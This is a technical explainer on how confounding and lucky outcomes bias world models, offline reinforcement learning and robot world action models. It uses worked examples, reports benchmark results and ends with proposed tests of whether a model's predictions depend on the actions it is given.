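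The model can also condition on the agent's intended action instead of on the bear. At each simulated step, Rezende and colleagues' model samples an intended action from its predictions, and the planner can choose its action in response. With data from the first agent, the best response is to follow the intention. This has a value of 0.425, which matches the first agent's reward in the real forest. If the reward for staying at home were only 0.4, this planner would correctly choose to visit the forest. To carry out such a plan, the agent has to compute its intentions from what it sees, in the same way as during data collection.

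However, the model can learn what happens when the agent acts against its intention only if the agent sometimes does so. In the tree-search experiments by Rezende and colleagues, the agent explored at random 1 per cent of the time. With two actions, half of the random choices would match the intention, so in 10,000 visits the first agent would hug against its intention about 25 times. An estimate of −0.35 from 25 hugs has a standard error of about 0.09.

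Exploration without a record of the intention is a much weaker remedy. For an agent that intends to hug only teddies, the partial model's value for "visit, then hug" is 1 − 0.75ε, so more than 53 per cent of the agent's actions would have to be random before this value fell below 0.6, the value of staying at home.

The developer can choose other variables for z:

| Recorded variable | Advantage | Drawback |
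|---|---|---|
| Agent's whole internal state | Supports the widest range of plans | Hard to predict, slow and full of irrelevant detail |
| Policy's probability for each action | Separates situations in which the policy behaves differently | A list of continuous numbers, which complicates search |
| Intended action | Has few possible values, so search stays cheap | Carries little information about the situation |

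Another method weights each recorded example by the new policy's probability of the action given z, divided by the old policy's probability. This requires refitting the model for every new policy, whereas with backdoor adjustment one model can evaluate many policies. If the old and new policies differ much, a few examples can also get most of the weight.

### Tests in simple environments

Rezende and colleagues first calculated what each model would learn from unlimited data, which separates the causal error from ordinary training error. They generated 500 random behaviour policies for a version of the bear example without the option to stay at home. The uncorrected model predicted higher rewards as the behaviour policy improved. With data from the optimal policy, it predicted a reward of 1, although the best possible average is 0.5. The model with the intended action never predicted more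 than an agent could earn.

With poor behaviour policies, the uncorrected model's predictions were too pessimistic. Planning with the corrected model could reverse the agent's intended action, which works well if the agent tends to hug grizzlies and run from teddies. When the agent could also stay at home, it did so for all 500 policies when planning with the corrected model, but went to the forest when planning with the uncorrected one.

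They then trained neural networks and used them for expectimax search, which takes the best value at each of the agent's decisions and the average over chance events. With the uncorrected model, the search consistently chose the forest once it looked at least three levels ahead, far enough to include the bear and the hug. The other models in the comparison solved the task.

MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man, was a harder test. Each game starts with two ghosts, which move at random. Rezende and colleagues trained all the models on data from the same pretrained policy so that differences in exploration would not affect the comparison. Planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward, whether by expectimax or by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many paths and concentrates on the promising ones. With the corrected model, Monte Carlo tree search found a much better policy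 than the one that produced the data.

Another experiment tested Dyna, a form of imagination training. The data came from an agent that visited the forest half of the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9, so it hugged bears at the same rates as the first agent. When a policy was trained inside the uncorrected model, its predicted reward was above 0.6, but it earned less than 0.6 in the real environment. With the corrected model, the policy earned the optimal reward, and the predicted reward was correct. The results cover 50 runs.

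### The 3D maze

The last experiment used images. An agent starts in a walled-off corridor of a T-shaped maze, and food appears at random in the left or right arm. The agent sees where the food is and walks to it. Rezende and colleagues gave the model the first three frames, which do not show the food, and then the agent's real actions. They checked whether the model's generated frames contained food.

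A model used for planning should generate food after a left turn about half the time, because turning does not move the food. The uncorrected model generated food far too often. In its training data, the agent turned left because the food was there, so the turn revealed where the food was. The corrected model, which used the policy's action probabilities as z, generated food about half the time. When it received the real probabilities instead of sampling its own, it generated food consistently, as it should, because those probabilities reveal which way the trained agent is likely to go.

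The correction failed later in training, when the policy became nearly deterministic. The agent almost never turned away from the food, and the corrected model also became too optimistic. Backdoor adjustment requires every relevant action to have some chance of occurring for every value of z, and this was no longer true in practice. Developers can prevent this problem by keeping a fixed amount of random exploration for as long as the model is learning from the agent's data.

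### Why MuZero suffers less than expected

MuZero's predictions are biased in a random environment, but Rezende and colleagues found that it performed surprisingly well there. They examined its search trees in the bear example and identified several reasons.

MuZero's value estimate after the first action is correct. The agent decides to visit the forest before it sees the bear, so the decision contains no hidden information. With data from the first agent above, MuZero would value the visit at 0.425 and only the later hug at 0.85. The correct estimate for the visit makes the search less likely to explore the forest.

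MuZero also learns which actions the agent usually takes and explores those first. If the agent usually stays at home, MuZero explores the forest less.

Its search scores an action by averaging the estimates from all the situations it explored after that action. The correct first estimate therefore keeps a substantial weight until many simulations have added biased estimates, so a longer search is less protected from the bias.

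Rezende and colleagues also tried adding chance events to the search tree. The extra branches made the search shallower, so it relied more on the correct early estimates and the uncorrected model's bias had less effect. But with this type of search, the uncorrected model still did worse in MiniPacman.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

Generating every recorded observation does not help if the behaviour policy used information that is missing from the recordings. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies this problem in sequence models. A sequence model learns to predict the actions and observations in recordings of an expert, and an agent can then act by sampling from the predicted actions.

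In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. In recordings of the expert, every opened box contains a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the agent opens. The correct probability is one half. They call this error a self-delusion, because the model treats the agent's own choice as evidence about where the prize is.

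Over many steps, the error can keep the agent from learning. In a demonstration with five slot machines, one machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The agent does not know which machine is best.

Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of their previous value, because the best machine fails 25 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. But if the model treats the choice as if the expert had made it, the choice alone multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model assigns machine 3 a higher probability of being the best after the loss than before the play.

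Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated past actions as evidence, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs. In one of them, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated past actions as interventions, the agent tried more machines at first, and over the last five rounds of each run it chose the best machine 14 times out of 15 in total. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation above explains the difference.

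Let θ be what the expert knew. After an action a and an observation o, the two methods update the probability of θ as follows:

ordinary conditioning: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the factor p(a | θ), so the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them.

The history h in a world model includes the agent's past actions, so the model may make false inferences from those actions even if the next action causes no such error.

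A neural network that has learned only p(x′ | h, a) cannot delete the factor, so Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training. The agent acts during training, and the model learns to predict the observations that follow the agent's own actions. To learn which action to take, the model is given the action the expert would have chosen in the same situation, so the expert must be available during training. A world model only has to predict observations, so it needs the agent's own actions but not the expert's.

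Expert recordings alone are not enough in general. Even if they contain every possible sequence of actions and observations, they don't include the value of θ for each one, so the developer needs additional assumptions about the hidden information.

The error is small when the observations reveal θ quickly, but serious when they are ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more data. If the agent can see through the lid of the box, it doesn't matter that the expert's choice would also have revealed the prize. Ortega and colleagues expect the observations to reveal θ quickly in many practical tasks. They also note that conditioning on a desired goal or return can create the same false evidence.

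### Why planners pick the most overvalued actions

Confounding affects some actions more than others. People take some actions whatever the circumstances, and the recordings give correct estimates of those actions' value. They take other actions only when they know that nothing will go wrong, so the recordings make those actions look safer than they would be in other circumstances.

A driver behind a lorry can see past it, but her car's camera is mounted too low to do so. She overtakes only when the road is clear, so nearly every recorded overtaking ends well. A model trained on the camera footage predicts that overtaking is safe and fast. A policy that copies the driver's average behaviour would overtake occasionally, but a planner that compares the predicted outcomes will overtake whenever it is behind a lorry.

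A wider search makes these planning errors worse because it examines more actions, and one inflated value can be enough to cause a bad choice. Imagination training has the same effect more gradually, because the imagined results keep reinforcing the choice. Dreamer 4's penalty for moving far from the players' behaviour does not rule out an action that players often take when they know it is safe.

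The agent can correct the error by acting, recording what happens and retraining the model. An agent that learns only from recordings does not get this correction before deployment.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Song and Cai tested their theorem on simulated data with a hidden factor whose strength they could control. As its strength rose from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of an ordinary sequence model under intervention rose from 0.043 to 16.309. The error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. In a separate test, the difference between the two models grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as the rollouts got longer.

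They also varied how well the observed action revealed the hidden factor. As the action revealed more, the causal model's advantage fell from 0.254 to 0.132. This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' expectation that informative observations reduce the problem, although the advantage did not disappear.

Song and Cai then studied large language model agents that coordinate several modules, such as payment and shipping. Their method, CausalCompose, looks for cases where other modules repeatedly respond to an action and uses them to build a causal graph. The agent can check a proposed action against the graph before carrying it out. The table shows success rates in per cent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

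| Agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence world model | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

These results are weaker evidence about confounding than the simulated data. CausalCompose did better than the agent with the true causal structure, so its advantage cannot come only from a more accurate graph. In one test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate with the true structure from 45 to 75 per cent without changing the graph, so presentation mattered a great deal. Song and Cai describe agent results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. CausalCompose's eight-point lead over an agent with no world model in ALFWorld could also be due to chance, since the test had only 134 tasks.

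Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, found a closely related error in reinforcement learning without a world model. Their method uses recordings to estimate the value of a chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. The recorded agent could react to what happened during the chunk, but a new agent that commits to the whole chunk can't. They measure the difference by how much the outcomes would change if an agent replayed the recorded actions without reacting to what happened.

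They prove that a small average difference is enough for an accurate estimate of the value of copying the data, but not for choosing the best chunk. If later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones, then for any average difference above zero there are cases in which the maximising agent loses almost half of the highest possible value. This happens because lucky and reliable successes get the same value estimate.

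A variation on the bear example illustrates the proof. Suppose an agent runs from every grizzly and nearly every teddy, and hugs a teddy once in every 100 visits. If its actions were replayed without looking at the bear, half of the hugs would go to a grizzly. That is only one visit in 200, so the average value of the data is almost right. But every recorded hug earned 1, so the planner chooses to hug and receives 0.25 on average.

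The guarantee is much stronger if the difference is small for every recorded chunk, not just on average. For chunks of ten actions and a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of at most 0.001 limits the loss to about 3 per cent of the highest possible value. The guarantee also requires the data to include the chunks that an optimal agent would use.

Li and colleagues partly address this by carrying out only the first action or first few actions of a chunk, then choosing again. They train a policy to produce only these first actions while still estimating values for longer chunks. This method outperformed the others they compared on the six hardest environments of OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recordings. The method also makes the policy easier to train, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding lucky chunks.

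In the original bear example, this remedy would come too late to prevent the first mistake. The planner would visit the forest because it expected a reward of 0.85. After seeing the bear, it could choose again and hug only teddies, which would raise its average reward from 0.25 to 0.5. That is still less than the 0.6 it would have earned at home.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) presents a world model that skips observations in this way. The model predicts the state several steps ahead from a chunk of actions, so each rollout needs fewer predictions and accumulates less error. Trained on up to 100 million recorded transitions, it did better than earlier world-model methods on difficult simulated tasks, particularly long ones.

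The model predicts one state for each chunk, which Park and colleagues found sufficient for their benchmarks. For random or partly hidden environments, they suggest a model that can represent several outcomes. Such a model would describe the recorded outcomes more accurately, but it would not remove the confounding. In the bear example, it would predict a reward of 1 for 90 per cent of hugs and −0.5 for the rest, and the average would still be 0.85.

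Their planner considers only chunks sampled from a policy that imitates the recordings, and picks the one with the highest value. This prevents it from exploiting errors on actions that nobody took. It also makes rare lucky chunks less likely to appear. If one chunk in 100 contains a hug, a sample of eight includes one only about 8 per cent of the time. But the first agent in the bear example hugs in half of its visits, so nearly every sample of eight would include a hug with an inflated value.

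### Collecting safer data from people

People do not record their intentions, but a developer can do so when people operate a robot remotely. The software occasionally replaces the operator's command with another safe action and records both the command and the action the robot carried out. The command then serves as the intended action in the backdoor formula.

In the spoon example, suppose the operators treat the two drawers alike. The spoon is in the left drawer 75 per cent of the time when they command the robot to open that drawer, and 25 per cent of the time when they command it to open the right one but the software opens the left one instead. Averaging over the two equally common commands gives the correct 50 per cent. This works only if the operator cannot predict the replacement and the software chooses it without using information that the model lacks.

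Recordings of robot play avoid the problem if the robot's policy receives only the information the model receives. But if the developer mixes them with the operators' recordings without marking the source, the model learns an average of the two. With equal numbers of left-drawer clips from each source, it would predict a spoon 62.5 per cent of the time.

An input that identifies who chose the actions solves this problem. The model can still learn how drawers and spoons move from the operators' recordings, and it can predict 50 per cent when the developer sets the input to "robot" during planning. This works only if there are enough of the robot's own recordings for the network to learn the difference.

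## Predicting the future from the goal instead of from actions

Most world action models generate a video of the future from an instruction. They can control robots well because the video is a proposal, showing what a successful attempt at task g would look like. A planner should not predict this way, because it has to forecast what follows if the agent takes action a, which is p(x′ | h, do(a)).

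Suppose a robot is told to open a stuck drawer. A good forecast of what happens when it pulls shows the drawer staying shut, whereas a good proposal shows it open, because every successful attempt ends that way.

| Question | Forecast | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the robot pulls now? | Answers it | Cannot answer it |
| Which of two grasps is more likely to hold? | Answers it | Cannot answer it |
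| How often would this plan work? | Answers it, with repeated rollouts | Cannot answer it |
| What would the finished task look like? | Only after a search for actions that finish it | Answers it |
| What could the robot try first? | Only after a search | Answers it |

Proposals cause problems when a planner treats them as forecasts, or when success in the recordings depended on luck. The second problem is easiest to see in an older family of models that choose actions based on a requested score.

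### Asking for a high return

Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known of these models, Decision Transformer, in 2021. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the earlier states and actions and the return still to come, which is the sum of the episode's remaining rewards. In use, the designer enters a high return, and the network outputs the action that usually preceded such a return in the recordings. The method needs neither a world model nor value estimates.

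With unlimited data, the network learns

p(a | h, R) = p(a | h) · p(R | h, a) / p(R | h),

where R is the requested return. An action gets a high probability if it often preceded R, however badly it turned out the rest of the time.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, while the second always gives 10. In the recordings, every episode with a return of 100 began with the first action. An agent conditioned on a return of 100 therefore always chooses that action and receives 1 on average instead of 10.

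Requesting a modest return can also fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the recorded player chooses equally often among a guaranteed return of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble returns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. In 300 episodes, the guaranteed option produces 100 returns of 1 and this gamble produces 50. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 will therefore choose this gamble a third of the time, and it earns ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average.

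The result also depends on the recorded player's habits. Suppose one slot machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, but the player uses it for only 100 of 1,000 plays. The other pays out 10 per cent of the time, and the player uses it for the other 900. Each machine produces 90 wins, so an agent that requests a win picks either machine with equal probability. It wins half of its plays, although it could win 90 per cent by always picking the first machine.

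Yang and colleagues found that copying only successful sequences also teaches a policy choices that worked by luck. Dreamer 4's imitation policy is trained this way, so it could learn such choices too. Dreamer 4's later imagination training can correct them, because the world model learns from recordings sampled uniformly, regardless of success.

The return is a label assigned in hindsight, so more data of the same kind does not help. Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Training on all five million frames instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve its play. The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, because repeating the actions gives the same return. Most standard benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

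### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Let z be the property of the episode that an agent of this kind requests, such as the return or the final state. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the agent achieves z reliably if and only if knowing z does not change the probabilities of the next state once the history and the action are known. In the earlier notation, this means I(x′; z | h, a) = 0, which is also the condition under which a task label adds nothing to a prediction. In games of chance, returns and final states usually violate this condition.

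Their method, ESPER, constructs a z that satisfies the condition. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Its loss falls if the clusters help to predict the player's actions, but rises if they help a second network to predict how the environment responds. In the gambling example, a good solution groups episodes by the action taken, with wins and losses together. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains a policy to act on a requested average. Every episode of the losing gamble is labeled −2.5, so when the requested return is 1, the policy chooses only the sure payment.

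The table shows each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a standard method that learns cautious value estimates from recordings.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, some of the recorded wins are lucky, because the opponent fails to defend the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time and part of the data comes from a player who always drops pieces there. The size of ESPER's lead in this game is uncertain, because the text of the paper puts Decision Transformer's best score at 0.2, not 0.8. All the results come from three training runs per method. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its clustering is sensitive to its training settings.

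Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores luck in the rewards themselves and can merge different behaviours that have the same average return. For example, if walking round a pond to the left or to the right earns the same return, asking for that return does not determine which way to go. Their method conditions the policy on z, a learned description of the next 20 steps. They constrain z to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already provide. A separate network estimates the return for each z. To act, the agent samples many values of z and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate.

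Earlier methods limited the total information z could carry about the future. That limit covers information about both luck and the agent's choices, so making it strict enough to remove the first also removes the second.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under the constraint, the estimated return equals the average return the agent will receive. They write the probability of an episode as a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities, and the constraint removes z from the environment probabilities. Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts have the same structure, with the task label appearing only in the policy.

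The theorem assumes that the networks learn perfectly and that the recordings show the environment's true response to each action. The second assumption fails in the spoon example, where the operators knew which drawer held the spoon. The method therefore removes selection by luck but not confounding by hidden information.

In tests with two slot machines like those above, the method came close to the best possible result at every setting, while Decision Transformer chose between the machines at random. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. With fairly good recordings, it did about as well as Decision Transformer. It did better when the recorded agent acted at random half of the time. At 70 per cent, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation. On simulated robots with added noise, the method usually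 did better than Decision Transformer, especially on hard tasks such as controlling a humanoid. It cannot combine the good parts of different episodes, as methods based on value estimates can.

### How world action models choose actions

A world action model uses a proposal to control a robot. Let x now stand for the video of the next few seconds and a for the chunk of actions over the same period. In *W2A*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) write the usual design as

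p(x, a | h, g) = p(x | h, g) · p(a | h, g, x).

The first factor generates a video from the instruction, and the second finds actions that fit the video. Some models generate the video and the actions at the same time.

The rules of probability also allow the opposite order, p(a | h, g) · p(x | h, g, a), which is a policy followed by a predictor. Both orders describe the same recordings equally well, but only the policy-first order lets a planner test another action by replacing a and generating a new x. When the video is generated first, replacing the actions leaves it unchanged.

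The robot may be unable to reach the proposed future from its present state. Success in the recordings may have depended on luck, like finding a diamond, or on something the operator knew, like the position of the spoon. The video model may also have learned from videos of people or stronger robots, and it can make mistakes, such as showing a cup pass through the edge of a shelf. Given an impossible video, the second factor still outputs the actions that best match it, although its training included no such videos.

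Robots limit the damage by carrying out a short chunk of actions and then looking again. If the left drawer is empty, the next proposal starts with that drawer open and can show the robot trying the right-hand one. *W2A* carries out only the first part of each chunk before computing a new one.

Looking again doesn't help if the first chunk does something irreversible, such as dropping a glass. It also doesn't correct a preference for lucky outcomes. An agent that gambles because it requested 100 will see that it lost and gamble again if it gets another turn.

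### Proposals that never finish the task

Short chunks, however, can leave a task unfinished. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that carry an object to the right place and then keep holding it. The video matches the actions, and each chunk looks like a sensible continuation, but no chunk includes the release. The paper calls this task-incomplete imagination.

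To find the cause, they used the same underlying video model to generate videos in 1.6-second chunks and in one 5-second stretch. The 5-second videos showed the task being completed more often. So the model had learned how the task ends, but a short chunk can look plausible without reaching the end.

Their remedy, Completion Aware Guidance, needs no retraining. At each step, it finds the instruction words that receive the most attention from the video and action tokens, and multiplies those words' keys and content vectors by 1.15. This gives the instruction more influence on what the model generates.

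They tested it on two world action models. DreamZero generates the future video, while Fast-WAM learns from video during training but does not generate any when it is used. For DreamZero, they ran three simulated tasks 50 times each. The success rate rose from 90 to 92 per cent for putting a cube in a bowl, from 60 to 72 for a can and a mug, and from 56 to 60 for a banana and a bin. The average rose from 69 to 75 per cent. For Fast-WAM, they ran nine tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark 30 times each, and the average rose from 64.4 to 70.0 per cent. Seven tasks improved and two got worse, including placing a can in a basket, which fell from 63 to 53 per cent. Neither average gain is large enough to rule out chance.

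Kim and colleagues also report that incomplete imagination fell from 79 to 40 per cent of DreamZero's failures. The success rates imply 47 failures in 150 attempts without guidance and 38 with it, so failures of this kind fell from about 37 to about 15, while other failures rose from about 10 to about 23. The guidance seems to make the robot finish its movement, as intended, but in many attempts the robot then fails in another way.

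A stronger instruction can help in a proposal because the robot has to commit to letting go of the cube at some point. The same change would harm a forecast, because the video would show the cube landing in the bowl even when the planner is testing what happens if the gripper opens too early.

### Choosing between plausible futures

*Plausible Future, Wrong Choice* (2026) studies tasks in which the same situation can call for different next steps. After nesting one cup in another, for example, the robot may need the red cup next in one task and the blue cup in another. A model that proposes the wrong cup generates a realistic video and a feasible movement, but for the wrong task. The paper calls this error stage confusion, which can also make a robot repeat or skip a step when two stages of one task look alike.

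The proposed system, TaskWAM, adds two kinds of tokens to an existing world action model. Mode tokens represent the requirements in the instruction, such as order, timing and which arm to use. State tokens summarise recent progress from the robot's actions, the resulting images and how those images changed. Another component uses both kinds of tokens to correct the video and the actions while the model generates them.

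The test, StageBench, consists of multi-stage tasks that share scenes, objects and movements but differ in details such as their order. With Fast-WAM as the base model, the average success rate over eight groups of tasks was:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 40.9 |
| With mode tokens | 56.4 |
| With mode and state tokens | 61.6 |
| Full TaskWAM | 69.4 |

The largest gain, from 11 to 65 per cent, was in arranging cubes by size. The same additions raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy from 32.6 to 45.5 per cent. On four tasks with real robots, TaskWAM completed the last stage 15 to 35 percentage points more often than Fast-WAM, with 10 to 20 trials per task variant.

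The researchers designed StageBench to provoke stage confusion, so its results show how much TaskWAM helps when the problem is common. On the 50 ordinary tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, where the base model had little room to improve, success rose by only about one point, from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent in tidy scenes and from 91.8 to 93.1 per cent in randomised ones.

The mode tokens carry information that no forecast could supply, because physics doesn't determine which cup the owner wants next. State tokens, by contrast, summarise the history h, and a predictor could use them without receiving the task.

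### Does the robot need to generate the future?

Generating video takes time, so some world action models learn to predict video during training but don't generate it in use. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that generates the video. The two models had the same five-billion-parameter video network, action network and training data. They differed only in an attention mask, which determined whether action tokens could attend to future-frame tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO tasks.

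| Test | Actions read the future | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Changed camera, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The two models did almost equally well on familiar tasks, but the one that reads the future tokens did better in every test of generalisation, with the largest difference in the last row. The video network can learn a new task from recordings without actions, but the action network benefits only if it can read what the video network has learned about the future.

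The finished video mattered little. The generator takes ten passes to turn random noise into clear frames. Zhou and colleagues stopped it after fewer passes and let the action network use whatever the video network had computed by then. In tests on one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass gave nearly the whole benefit, and the other nine added at most 1.8 percentage points.

Simple-WAM builds on this result. It makes one pass over pure noise and never produces a clear frame. It takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the model that generates the video and 62 for the one that ignores the future. In the test with changed conditions, it reached 79.5 per cent, better than either. On a real robot, it succeeded in 88 per cent of trials on a new task after seeing video of the task without actions, compared with 69 per cent for the model that generates the video.

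These results suggest that the action network relies on the video network's internal representation of what should happen rather than on a finished picture. A clear, convincing video is therefore weak evidence of why the robot chose its actions, and even weaker evidence of what those actions will do. Zhou and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for larger models or those pretrained on large robot datasets.

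*W2A* trains the action network to imitate the video network's internal features and then removes the video network, which makes it about 21 times faster than a typical world action model. On the CALVIN benchmark, in an environment that was not in the training data, the action network completed an average of 4.30 out of five consecutive tasks, compared with 4.33 for an earlier method that keeps its video network. Training the action network on those features may therefore preserve some of the generalisation that is lost when it cannot read the future tokens. The two papers use different models and tests, so this explanation is uncertain.

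### The case for predicting from instructions

Supporters of world action models can point out that a robot has to choose among many futures, and the instruction specifies which one its owner wants. In StageBench, two tasks can have the same history up to some point, then require different movements. Without the instruction, a model could at best produce a mixture of the two.

Another argument for predicting from the goal is practical, since developers can start from large video models that already accept text and have learned from far more video than any robot dataset contains. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that such a model can also learn new tasks from video without recorded actions. An action-only predictor benefits less from such video because it needs recorded actions.

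Both arguments are sound when the video is used to propose actions, and the success rates support them. A policy's internal video can be too optimistic as long as the resulting actions work. But neither argument justifies using the same video to decide whether an action is safe or which of two actions is better.

Text is also an imprecise way to control a video. *STORM* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that similar instructions can be paired with very different motions in the training data, whereas an action specifies the motion in numbers.

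### Proposing and checking

A builder who wants the benefits of both can give the system two separate interfaces:

1. A proposer receives the history and the instruction, and suggests several chunks of actions.
2. A predictor receives the history and one chunk at a time, without the instruction, and generates several rollouts of each.
3. A scorer receives the rollouts and the instruction, and averages the scores for each chunk.
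4. The robot carries out the start of the best chunk, looks again and repeats the process.

In the choice between a 1 per cent chance of 100 and a sure 10, a proposer that requests both returns would suggest both actions. The predictor would give them average returns of 1 and 10, and the robot would take the 10. But if the proposer requested only 100, the robot would gamble even if the proposer and the predictor both worked perfectly, because it would have no other candidate. The builder should therefore request a range of outcomes, or add candidates from a policy that copies the recordings without a goal.

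One rollout per candidate is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the proposer generates the gamble eight times and the sure payment once. With one rollout each, the chance that at least one gamble pays 100 in the model and is chosen is about 8 per cent (1 − 0.99⁸). Averaging many rollouts of the same action makes this mistake less likely.

STORM comes close to this design. An existing robot policy, CogACT, proposes eight chunks of actions, and a video model predicts their results and rewards. Monte Carlo tree search looks for the best sequence up to three chunks ahead. On four simulated tasks, STORM succeeded in 51.0 per cent of trials and CogACT alone in 47.9 per cent. Each task had 24 variations, so the difference is three successes in 96 trials, which could easily be chance. In one example, CogACT kept repeating a failed grasp while STORM switched to another and succeeded,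 so the predictions can sometimes distinguish a bad action from a better one.

However, STORM's video model receives the instruction as well as the actions, so a predicted success may come partly from the instruction, and the check is not independent of the proposal. Lin and colleagues compare their model with an "action-only" version, but that version still receives the instruction and lacks the training on rewards. To separate the two interfaces, a builder could give the instruction only to the part that predicts rewards, using a mask like Dreamer 4's if that part shares a network with the video model.

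The predictors in Dreamer 4 and *PlayPolicy* take no task input, but neither system is a full example of this design. Dreamer 4 does not use its predictor to check actions in the game, and *PlayPolicy*'s proposer receives no goal, so it can only produce a useful movement by chance.

Such a system can still use the proposer's video. The scorer can treat the video's last frame as a picture of the goal and give the highest score to the chunk whose forecast comes closest to it. If no forecast comes close, the proposed goal may be unreachable, and the robot can request another proposal or ask a person for help.

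Checking every chunk may be too slow. Lin and colleagues note that the computation needed to generate video limits how far and how widely STORM can search. A robot can save time by running the predictor only before steps that are hard to undo, such as letting go of a glass, and following the proposer for the rest.

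## Testing whether predictions follow the actions

A world model used to check a robot's plans has to correctly predict the results of actions that nobody recorded. Developers usually test world models on held-out recordings, which contain only the actions that people or policies chose. A model can do well on that test while barely using the actions.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model that copies the present gets most of the future right. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *SCRATCHWORLD*, measured how high copying scores. Their benchmark uses programs from Scratch, a visual programming environment, because a computer can replay them exactly and record every variable. In one small game, the player moves a basket to catch apples. Pressing the right arrow key changes six of the game's 496 recorded values, including the basket's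 position and the score, so a prediction that nothing changes matches 98.8 per cent of the values. In tests with longer sequences of actions, copying the starting state matched 91.4 per cent.

Rare failures also have little effect on the average error. Suppose 970 of 1,000 held-out clips show a successful grasp and 30 show a failed one. One model always predicts success, with an image error of 0.080 on the successes and 0.100 on the failures, so its average error is 0.0806. A second model predicts every failure correctly, but its slightly blurrier images give it an error of 0.082 on every clip. Choosing by average error selects the first model, even though its predictions don't distinguish good grasps from bad ones.

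Held-out recordings also share the confounders of the training data. In the spoon example, the operators know where the spoon is in the held-out clips too, so a predictor that infers the spoon's location from their choice of drawer stays accurate.

### Four tests

The following tests check for these faults directly. The label test comes first because it takes minutes and because a leak would distort the other tests' results.

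| Test | Hold fixed | Change | Measure | A bad result points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | History, actions, random noise | Task label | Differences between frames; gradient | A leak in the mask |
| Actions | History, label, random noise | Actions, including some that must fail | Predicted outcomes | Ignored actions or optimism bias |
| Success rates | Starting situations, scoring method | Who chose the actions | Predicted minus real success rate | Confounding, or training clips selected by outcome |
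| Play | Starting frame | A person's actions, against the usual pattern | Events that no action caused | Predicting from the apparent aim |

### Changing only the task label

The developer takes a recorded history and a fixed sequence of actions, then runs the model once with each task label, using the same random noise each time. The actions must come from a file, because the policy head would choose different ones for different tasks. If the mask works, the predicted frames are identical across labels apart from rounding error, as the proof for Dreamer 4's mask shows. Running the same label twice measures the rounding error. The rollout should cover several frames, since some leaks affect only later ones.

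The developer should also compute the gradient of the generated frames with respect to the numbers that represent the label. A correct mask leaves no path from the label to the frames, so the gradient is zero. Software normally differentiates a single number, so the developer can combine the frames' values into one number with a randomly weighted sum. In an unweighted sum, effects of opposite sign could cancel.

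A zero gradient does not prove that the label has no effect on the frames, because the gradient will also be zero if the program stops gradients somewhere along the path. Comparing frames across labels catches this mistake. The gradient can reveal a leak when the labels compared happen to produce similar frames.

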